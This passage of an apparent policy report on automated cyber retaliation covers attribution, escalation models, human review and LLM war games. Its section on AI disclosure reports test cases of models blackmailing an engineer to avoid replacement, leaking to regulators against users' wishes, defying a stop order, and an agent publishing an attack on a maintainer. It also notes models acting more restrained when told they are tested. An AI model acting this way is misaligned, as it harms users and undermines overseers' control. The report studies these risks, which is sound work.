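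Other governments published different parts of the case on the same day. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) named Unit 61240, the part of Centre 16 responsible for spying on France. Nextgov's *Russian hackers exploit weak router security to breach critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the United States and 12 partners warned companies that the centre was breaking in through badly protected routers. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, including three senior officers of Russian military intelligence. The EU did not add Centre 16 itself to its sanctions list that day, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*. Governments evidently decided separately whether to name a unit and whether to punish it.

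The accusation came more than six months after the attack on the grid, and France was describing activity that went back to 2017 and earlier. These delays show that the governments saw little need to accuse anyone within hours. They don't show how long the technical work took, because some of the time probably went to diplomacy and sanctions procedures.

*Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) describes public attribution as a series of trade-offs. The most familiar is between naming an attacker and protecting intelligence. Bob Stasio, who worked at the NSA and Cyber Command, told CyberScoop of cases in which his colleagues knew everything that hackers were doing to American companies but were not allowed to reveal the technical evidence. Once hackers learn that somebody is watching, they change their methods and the watcher loses access. Software on the attacked network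 would have no information about another agency's existing access to the attacker's systems, so an automatic announcement could end that agency's operation.

EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* explains that officials also consider the victim and their own relations with the accused state. A company may not want customers to learn of a breach, and a government may be in the middle of talks that an accusation would wreck. Support from allies makes an accusation more credible, but persuading them takes time. Allison's *UK exposes Russian zero click campaign stealing emails* describes another exposure of Russian hackers, in which agencies from 15 other countries put their names to a British advisory.

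A government may also be sure which state attacked it but unable to prove it publicly. If it withholds evidence to protect a source, the accused state can more easily deny the accusation. A system could protect other agencies' sources by publishing only evidence from its own network, but that evidence would often be too weak to justify naming a state.

No military is publicly known to have a system that discloses such information without a person's approval. In the closest public example, a person approves the upload of a file to VirusTotal, and antivirus companies then automatically collect the file and use it to update their products. A mistaken upload could therefore spread through automated systems before the person who approved it noticed the error.

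### AI models that disclosed or threatened to disclose

Evidence of AI systems disclosing information unprompted comes from civilian models. In May 2025, Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4, mostly in invented settings. In one, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails indicated that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs.

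That figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the test so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

In another test, closer to automatic disclosure, Claude Opus 4 was managing information for a simulated drug company and found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. It had instructions to "act boldly" in service of its values. A user had asked only a simple, loosely related question, but the model emailed two US government offices and copied a news outlet before the user could intervene.

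Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found them in 58 conversations with Claude Opus 4 and 36 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include other actions, such as locking users out of systems, so they do not measure how often the models disclosed information. Anthropic thought this sort of whistleblowing might be appropriate in principle but warned that it could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A system investigating an intrusion will nearly always have incomplete information, and the intruder may have planted some of it.

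Later training reduced the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Its average misconduct rate across three tests, one of them for blackmail, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the assistant's ethical reasoning to the examples brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. According to Heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on Anthropic's evaluation of such behaviour. But good results on one kind of test don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever blackmailed anyone, still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

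Newer models from other companies have also disclosed information without permission. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which models helped a fictional founder close a start-up. The founder was telling investors that $180,000 remained, a figure that left out a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the investors his notice, then found stronger evidence against him and passed it to the lawyer handling the closure. He told the model to stop, but later, while he was away, it warned investors not to rely on the notice. In another run, GPT-5.5 helped him hide the payment.

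Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each model, but they counted how often models tampered with company records, not how often models leaked information. They also searched deliberately for failures, so the results show that unprompted disclosure can still happen, but not how common it is. In other tests, models coached people to disclose confidential information, which blocking a model's outgoing messages would not prevent.

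### The attack on a software maintainer

In the best-known real case, in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent had first researched his background.

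Shambaugh found that the post was about 1,100 words long and appeared eight hours into the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent asked about comments, the operator had usually replied with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's configuration file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to harm anyone.

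This is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it doesn't prove that the agent acted alone. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one victim's estimates, and no outsider has the agent's full records. If the operator's account is true, "dont ask me" was a crude form of pre-authorisation that covered a personal attack as well as routine replies.

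The damage also proved hard to undo. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica then used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The site later admitted this. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that the law has not settled who is liable when an automated system wrongly discloses information, or whether European whistleblower protections cover people who delegate disclosure to software.

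None of these cases involved a military, which could prevent most of these failures by training its own model, keeping it on a closed network and giving it no way to publish. The tests also put models in conflict with their users, whereas a retaliatory system would publish on its commander's orders. The more relevant danger is that it would rely on bad evidence when carrying out a broad instruction. The drug company test and the Matplotlib case show how quickly a model that can reach the public can turn general encouragement into a specific accusation.

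### Malware and disclosure compared

Disclosure is usually less dangerous than malware at first but harder to reverse. An operator may be able to unlock a file that malware has locked, but nobody can recall a document that thousands of people have copied. A government that withdraws a false accusation and apologises may repair some of the damage to a reputation, but some readers will see only the original accusation.

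An accusation against a state also needs every step of attribution to be right, while malware that disables a relay only has to reach the right machine. Software accurate enough to remove malware from known servers may therefore be far too inaccurate to name a culprit. Releasing a malware sample avoids this problem because the file is useful to defenders whoever wrote it.

Malware is more likely than disclosure to harm bystanders directly, for example by stopping a hospital's computers, but disclosure can harm them too. If the military published the hospital server's address as evidence, other criminals would learn where to find a badly protected machine. Leaked files might identify an informant, who could be killed. The military can also hurt itself by revealing how it detected the attack, just as using malware can hurt it once the other side captures and studies the code.

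Speed is a much weaker reason to automate accusations than to automate blocking. An accusation will usually be just as effective a few hours later, once an officer has had time to read it. Technical warnings about fast-spreading malware are more urgent, because an hour's delay can let it infect many more computers. A military could reasonably let software send defenders the information they need to recognise the malware, provided that the software first removed the victim's data and accused nobody.

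## Escalation between automated systems

If a country's software retaliates over a false alarm, the harm is limited when the country it strikes investigates before responding. If that country also has software that retaliates automatically, the two systems can react to each other before anyone has found the mistake.

Suppose Country A's software mistakes an overnight backup for a theft and disables a military server in Country B. B's software detects the attack, correctly attributes it to A, and disables two servers in return. A's software detects that strike and treats it as further evidence that B is hostile. Every alarm after the first is accurate, so a better detector could have prevented the exchange but can't end it.

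### A simple model

Suppose each side responds with r times the force it perceives, and assume for now that it perceives force accurately. The nth response is then rⁿ times as forceful as the first act.

| Responses so far | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1 | 6.7 | 38 |

At r = 1.2, each response is a fifth stronger than the one before, an increase a designer might defend as modest and useful for deterrence. By the twentieth response, however, the strength is about 38 times that of the first act. At r = 0.9, it is about an eighth. These figures are the same at any speed, but speed affects who can intervene, since twenty responses take 100 seconds at five seconds each and almost three weeks at one a day.

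*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes the same contrast as negative feedback, which pushes a system back towards where it started, and positive feedback, which drives it further away. The dividing line here is r = 1, and misperception can push two cautious countries above it. Suppose both governments want to calm any conflict, so they build software that answers with 0.9 times the force of an attack. If the software overestimates that force by a third, perhaps because it counts every disconnected computer as destroyed, each side answers with 1.2 times the true force and the conflict escalates.

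One side's restraint can make up for the other's aggression, because the outcome depends on the product of the two sides' ratios of force returned to force received. If A answers each attack with 1.2 times the force and B with 0.8 times, the product is 0.96 and the exchange slowly dies out. If B answers with 0.9 times the force, the product is 1.08 and the force roughly doubles over twenty responses.

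### What the model leaves out

Real systems run out of targets, so software that may act only against 12 listed servers has nothing left to do once it has disabled them. A ceiling on force does not end an exchange in this way. If neither side can exceed five times the force of the first act, and each response is 1.2 times as strong as the last (r = 1.2), the exchange reaches the ceiling at the ninth response and continues at that level until somebody runs out of tools or stops it.

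Cyberattacks also fail often, because the other side has fixed the flaw or runs different software. If one strike in five fails unnoticed, and so provokes no response, only about 1 per cent of exchanges last for twenty responses. A failed strike that the other side detects may still provoke a response.

People can also interrupt an exchange. If r = 1.2, stopping after five responses would limit the escalation to 2.5 times the first act. The usual example of a person who doubted a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose new early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, recounts the case in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Petrov distrusted the new system, thought five missiles made no sense as an opening attack, learned that ground radars had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction.

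The omissions described so far make the model overstate the risk of escalation, but others make it understate the risk. A misdirected strike can hit a third country that has its own automated system, which adds another participant to the exchange. Escalation may also be sudden rather than gradual, for instance if malware disables an air-defence radar and the other side concludes that bombers are on their way. Acton (2020) adds in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state might mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces. In that case the first act involves no force, so no value of r applied to it could predict the response.

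A more basic problem is that force in cyberspace has no unit of measurement. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) observes that researchers rarely measure escalation with transparent rules and often use the number or severity of incidents instead. The model can show how small excesses add up, but without such a unit nobody can use it to forecast a particular crisis.

### The flash crash and the "flash war"

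On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. An investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the stock market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It therefore sold faster when other firms' programs traded more, much as each side in the escalation model strikes in response to the other's strikes.

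FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fall in futures ended after an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that ran the futures market, paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the original program kept selling unchanged until 2:51. The pause was enough to break the loop without anyone finding or fixing its cause.

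Scharre uses this episode to argue that militaries could stumble into a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can control. Scharre argues that competition makes this more likely, because a military that keeps people in charge may lose to a rival whose machines decide badly but quickly. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which leaders try to look tough by programming red lines into drone fleets, one violation triggers the next, and the resulting war kills almost everyone.

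The comparison with markets holds in several ways. Each program can follow its instructions correctly and still contribute to a result that nobody wanted. Rival firms, like rival militaries, keep their programs secret, so no one can test how they interact beforehand. Current cyber tools also seem to do little to prevent such a result, since *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that they lack safeguards to limit escalation between interacting agents.

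The comparison with the 2010 flash crash fails most clearly over who can stop the automated systems. CME could pause everyone who traded futures on its market, whatever their programs were doing, but no organisation can pause the cyber forces of two hostile states. Even the stock market only partly had a common operator in 2010. Shares traded on many exchanges with different rules, and regulators suspected that the New York Stock Exchange had made things worse by slowing its own trading while other exchanges carried on, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Regulators later approved a uniform five-minute halt, across all US markets, for any stock that moved 10 per cent in five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Hostile states have no shared regulator to approve such a rule, so they would have to agree on it with each other.

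In markets, a falling price also attracts buyers who hope to profit, which helps push the price back up. The exchanges also later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody profits in the same way from calming two hostile militaries, and an outage at a hospital cannot be undone afterwards as a trade can.

But two other differences make a purely cyber flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can place a new order instantly, whereas a long exchange of strikes would use up the access that each side had obtained beforehand. And if both systems only retaliate, either country can end the exchange by switching its own system off, because the other system then has nothing to retaliate against. Scharre's claim that war offers no way to call a timeout is true when both sides are trying to win, but too strong for two systems that only retaliate. However, a commander under attack would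 not know which situation applied, and the country that stopped would have to leave the last strike unanswered.

### Public support for retaliation

Whether r is above or below 1 when people make the decisions is partly an empirical question. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, two American political scientists, surveyed almost 1,100 US citizens through an online labour market and described the results in Good Authority. Each respondent read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant that caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout, making nine versions in all (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*). Because the consequences were the same for each kind of attack, differences in the answers should reflect the means of attack.

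When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent of respondents supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55 per cent in response to a conventional attack and 62 per cent in response to a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a deadly cyberattack, doubt that anyone can identify the attacker, or find malware less frightening than bombs. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that the reason is still unclear because cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses.

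These results show some reluctance, but two respondents in five still wanted airstrikes, and people who had just lived through such an attack might well be angrier than people reading about one. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* that Americans generally preferred to retaliate in kind but became willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage rose.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy instead of the general public. They asked how to respond to attacks that the aggressor could or could not plausibly deny, including cyberattacks and attacks by proxy groups. Deniable attacks made cadets more likely to escalate, but the responses they chose were less intense. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this by how much there is to lose by going further, which is little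 after a minor attack and a great deal after a major one. In the escalation model, r is above 1 for small acts and falls as the stakes rise. An exchange between people who respond this way would tend to grow at first and then level off.

Automated systems would not have this caution by default. A rule that measured only damage would treat a cyberattack and a bombing alike if they had the same effects, and would apply the same r to the twentieth strike as to the first. A designer could sensibly program r to fall as force rises, but the software would still have to assess correctly how far the exchange had escalated.

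### The record of cyber conflict

Governments have generally been restrained as well. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, in a report for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 272 major cyber operations between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 disruption and 35 degradation. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, quotes their conclusion that "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." Kreps and Schneider cite evidence from war games that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force.

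According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, the later version of the dataset behind these counts covers operations between rival states and excludes criminals and other non-state groups. It also cannot include operations that remain secret, so a government that secretly answers one intrusion with another might appear in the data as doing nothing.

Peace also doesn't prove that there was little pressure to escalate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes this point about the Cold War, when de-escalation succeeded despite high pressure, and expresses doubt that the same mechanisms will work as well in conflicts that involve AI. This is the main reason to be cautious about the cyber record. Between 2000 and 2016, officials took time to investigate, argued about the evidence and often decided that a response was not worth the trouble. Automated retaliation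 removes those delays, so the record of restraint is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

The record also comes mostly from peacetime or from wars between unequal opponents. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* argues that escalation is most likely when a cyber operation seems to threaten a state's ability to fight, especially during a war. Its scenarios are hypothetical, and it advises caution about them. But SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute, finds that recent wars already combine cyber operations with attacks on land, at sea and in the air, which strains the traditional barriers between them.

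### War games with language models

Researchers have also used language models as the decision-makers in simulations. Most of this work began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the study put models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, and arms races developed even from a neutral start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were nonetheless more common and that violent or nuclear ones were rare. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

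In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

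Payne's simulated accidents are the part of the study most relevant to automated retaliation. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more forceful one and told only that model that this was an error. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident intensified an already extreme choice. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

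GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons more often under time pressure, in every game with a deadline compared with 17 per cent of games without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

Later experiments have been simpler but larger. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking a peaceful opponent gave the best result, but mutual peace was better than mutual war. With two players, 65 per cent of games ended in conflict, nearly always in the first round. The rate rose to 81 per cent with three players and to 100 per cent when the players knew which round would be the last. In two-player games, allowing public messages cut the rate to 42.5 per cent, even though the players were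 free to break their promises.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. When the researchers asked the same question five times and shuffled the options, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

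### What simulated crises can show

None of these figures is an estimate of how often a real cyber system would escalate. The models played heads of state with invented arsenals, while a military would probably give its software a short list of approved tools and no authority over missiles. The games also encouraged dramatic moves, since Payne's rewarded winning and Chupilkin's rewarded a surprise attack. Much automated retaliation would follow fixed rules, which these experiments did not test.

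The bias can also run the other way. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. A model that recognises a test might therefore show more restraint in it than in use, although the experiment tested only an explicit announcement, and models may react less strongly to subtler clues.

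The simulations are better evidence of what to check in a deployed system, such as whether it responds the same way to the same situation twice, how it reacts to a deadline, and what it does after its own mistake. A military could test these behaviors by running its retaliation software against a copy of itself, and against imitations of rival systems, on a simulated network. The tests would give a rough estimate of r for the combinations tried, but they would not show how a rival's real software behaves, and an average could hide a rare run that gets out of control.

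### The case for automatic deterrence

The strongest argument for automated retaliation starts from the evidence of human restraint. If officials usually ignore cyberattacks and the public hesitates to punish them, attackers have little to fear. Punishment that comes months later barely deters them. Software could make punishment fast and almost certain. It could also make threats more believable, because a leader who has handed over the decision can no longer back down. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason.

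Retaliation can also be milder and still deter if it is more certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft is worth 10 to an attacker. A government that deliberates for months retaliates after one theft in twenty and inflicts a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, so the attacker still gains from the theft. If software strikes the real attacker after eight thefts in ten, a loss of only 20 per strike raises the expected loss to 16, which is more than the theft is worth. On this view, automation would let a state rely on mild, reliable responses instead of rare, dangerous ones, which should make escalation less likely.

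Slow defence is also becoming riskier. When an AI agent can break into a network in a few hours, a victim who needs a week to respond may have nothing left to protect. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, recommends "swifter, timely and proportionate action" against intrusions that fall short of force, but this recommendation is not a call to automate the response.

Past experience does not refute this argument. The United States disabled a Russian troll farm, the Internet Research Agency, on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, and Marks found no evidence that this dissuaded Russia from further cyberattacks. But this was a single operation that officials chose to carry out, so it shows little about how an opponent would act if it could expect a response every time.

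The need for speed, however, mostly supports automated blocking. Schneider points out that deterrence by denial, which discourages attackers by making their attacks fail, does not need confident attribution or political will. Retaliation adds to blocking only if it changes the attacker's next decision.

### Secret systems and misdirected strikes

The system can change that decision only if the attacker knows about it. MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, could not have deterred anyone who had never heard of it. A government could announce that it retaliates automatically and keep the details secret, but rivals would then have to take its word for it. Demonstrating the system would be more convincing, but War on the Rocks notes that cyber capabilities often lose their value once disclosed, because opponents fix the flaws and adapt. Schneider found no evidence from war games that cyber operations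 work well as signals, partly because the other side has trouble connecting an action to its effect.

Publishing the rules for retaliation would make the threat clearer, but attackers would also learn from them how to avoid punishment. In the example of the theft worth 10, suppose the attacker works through other people's computers so well that the software strikes the attacker after only one theft in ten, and most of its strikes hit someone else. The attacker's expected loss falls from 16 to 2, so the theft is profitable again.

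Deterrence also depends on sparing countries that hold back. A country that expects to be hit whether or not it attacks has less reason to refrain, and more reason to build a retaliatory system of its own. Worse, a system that can be fooled by forged evidence may attract attacks. A third country that wanted A and B to fight could send A's software a few forged traces of B's malware, which could lead A's system to strike B and B's system to strike back.

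The deterrence argument is most convincing for a narrow system with a known opponent, such as the software that pauses a flooding program on 12 listed servers. A government could announce that response in advance without revealing much, and an outsider could not easily redirect it at anyone else. But losing the use of 12 servers for a few hours would do little harm to the attacker, and a state determined to keep flooding its neighbour's tax office would probably rent replacements.

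## What human review can mean at machine speed

Recent measurements give good support for automatic blocking and much less for automatic retaliation. A military might accept that automated retaliation can hit the wrong party and escalate a conflict, but argue that it has no alternative because attacks move faster than people can review a response. This argument holds only if intrusions take minutes or seconds, people cannot react in that time, and retaliation has to be as fast as blocking.

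### How fast intrusions move

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures how long intruders take to move from the first computer they enter to others on the same network. Criminal groups took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one case the intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. No officer could approve a block in 27 seconds, and 29 minutes leaves little time to wake somebody, explain the problem and get an answer.

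*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group does not necessarily do its damage 22 seconds later.

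Kutscher also reports much longer times, with intruders going unnoticed for a median of 14 days and spies for 122. The theft through the hospital's server is espionage. If it went unnoticed for 122 days, an officer who spent an hour deciding whether to retaliate would add about 0.03 per cent to the delay. Response time is properly counted from when the defender detects the intruder, but spies do much of their copying before then, and faster retaliation does not shorten that period.

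AI has made attacks much faster, though whole intrusions still tend to take hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intruder whose AI agents did weeks of work in less than a day. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a lone attacker needed 72 hours for a cloud intrusion that would once have taken weeks. In November 2026, Google described the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' tools traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces, which should make such attacks easier to notice. These times will probably keep falling, and defenders should plan for whole attacks that take minutes. That is a reason to block attacks faster, but it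 doesn't affect how soon a punishment must follow.

### What an hour's delay costs

Some responses are nearly worthless after an hour, while others lose nothing.

| Response | Value after an hour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the intruder's connection | Little | The files have gone |
| Deleting stolen copies from a relay | Often little | The thief may have moved them |
| Tracing a live connection | Often little | The intruder may have logged off |
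| Stopping a server that is sending harmful commands | Little, if blocking has failed | The damage is done |
| Warning other defenders about new malware | Reduced | It may have spread |
| Disabling the attacker's computers as punishment | Nearly all | The attacker still needs them |
| Naming the responsible state | All | Officials can check the evidence first |

The urgent responses all interrupt something in progress, which punishment does not. Any deterrent effect of punishment depends on the attacker expecting it, and an hour's delay barely changes that expectation. A punitive strike can still lose some value if the attacker finds and closes the defender's planned way in, but this could happen at any time, including before the attack.

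Deleting the stolen copies is the hardest of these cases. If the software entered the hospital's server within seconds, it might remove the files before the intruder moved them, and waiting for an officer would lose that chance. But the software could not confirm that it had found every copy, so the benefit would be uncertain even if it deleted the files instantly. Somebody has to judge whether that benefit justifies interfering with a hospital's computer, which depends on what the files contain.

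An hour is also probably more time than the decision needs. A duty officer who was awake could probably read a short summary and decide in ten minutes. The officer in the hospital case is asleep because the military chose not to staff the night shift, and a military that can afford to build retaliatory software can afford round-the-clock staffing.

An intrusion in July 2026 shows how defence can be fast without retaliation. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that the agent ran the intrusion from start to finish, and that the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The agent turned out to come from security testing at OpenAI. Software that struck back at the source would have attacked another American company, or whatever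 machine the agent was working from, over a test that went wrong.

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

If a person must approve each act, the software in the hospital case takes no action beyond the block until the officer wakes up. The officer can then ask who owns the server, which the software never checked. Only this form of control requires a person to judge the evidence before the strike. Approval becomes a formality when requests arrive all night, or when the screen shows only a confidence score and a button.

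A supervisor with the power to stop the system could not save the hospital from a five-second strike, because it would finish before anyone had read the alert. A compulsory 15-minute delay would help if the supervisor were awake. But one person may be watching twenty systems, and each strike goes ahead if that person does nothing. A designer could instead make each strike lapse unless the supervisor confirms it, but that is the same as requiring approval of each act.

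Pre-authorisation can work at any speed, so its value depends on its limits. A limit on targets would protect the hospital if it listed known servers, but not if it allowed action against "any server that receives stolen files". A limit on effects could let the software pause the relay program but not wipe the disk, so a mistake would do less harm. A time limit matters because internet addresses change hands, and a server an attacker rented in March may belong to a clinic by June.

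Limiting the number of uses reduces the total harm but does not make the software's targeting more accurate. With the weaker detector in the invented example and a cap of three strikes a day, almost three a day would still hit the wrong party. But the cap would make a person look at the results before a fourth strike, and it would stop an exchange with another automated system early.

Advance approvals also tend to grow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a programming tool that asks permission before running commands on a user's computer. By June 2026, about half of its active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A tired commander could similarly replace a list of 12 servers with a whole country's networks, or renew an expired approval without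 reading it.

### How readily people defer to machines

Anthropic also tested how well people review single requests. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check refused 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the case for switching its customers to that check. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so officers might well be more careful. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

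In ordinary use, people rejected 3 per cent of the tool's requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach rather than because they spotted a danger. Still, the difference suggests that officers would examine a few whole operations more closely than a stream of small steps.

Military evidence is more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be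 percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent of trials and the public in about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The study also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their first answer, which may include people who were right from the start. But people do wrongly overrule machines. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

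The two experiments imply very different results for retaliation. In the invented example, the better detector would direct three strikes a day at the wrong party. Officers who caught mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would let 2.6 of the three through. If officers deferred to wrong advice only as often as the cadets did, about one strike every four days would get through because of deference. The second figure is optimistic, because some officers would make the same mistake without the software's advice, and a server log is harder to judge than a picture of an aircraft.

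The gap may exist because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the testers only had to press a button. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. An officer could therefore look at the evidence and record a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation.

Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the errors larger.

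Expertise seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their real work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed security analysts through 108 alerts with an AI assistant. The assistant labelled 40 of them uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless, so software that retaliated on uncertain alerts would mostly have been responding to harmless activity. The analysts also did more than approve the assistant's drafts. They removed its recommendation from 24 of the 40 uncertain alerts and from 10 of the 30 it called malicious, in some cases because somebody had already acted.

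Reviewers might do worse as the software becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A commander could check for this by occasionally adding false requests to the queue, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the officers caught.

### Three ways to write the rule

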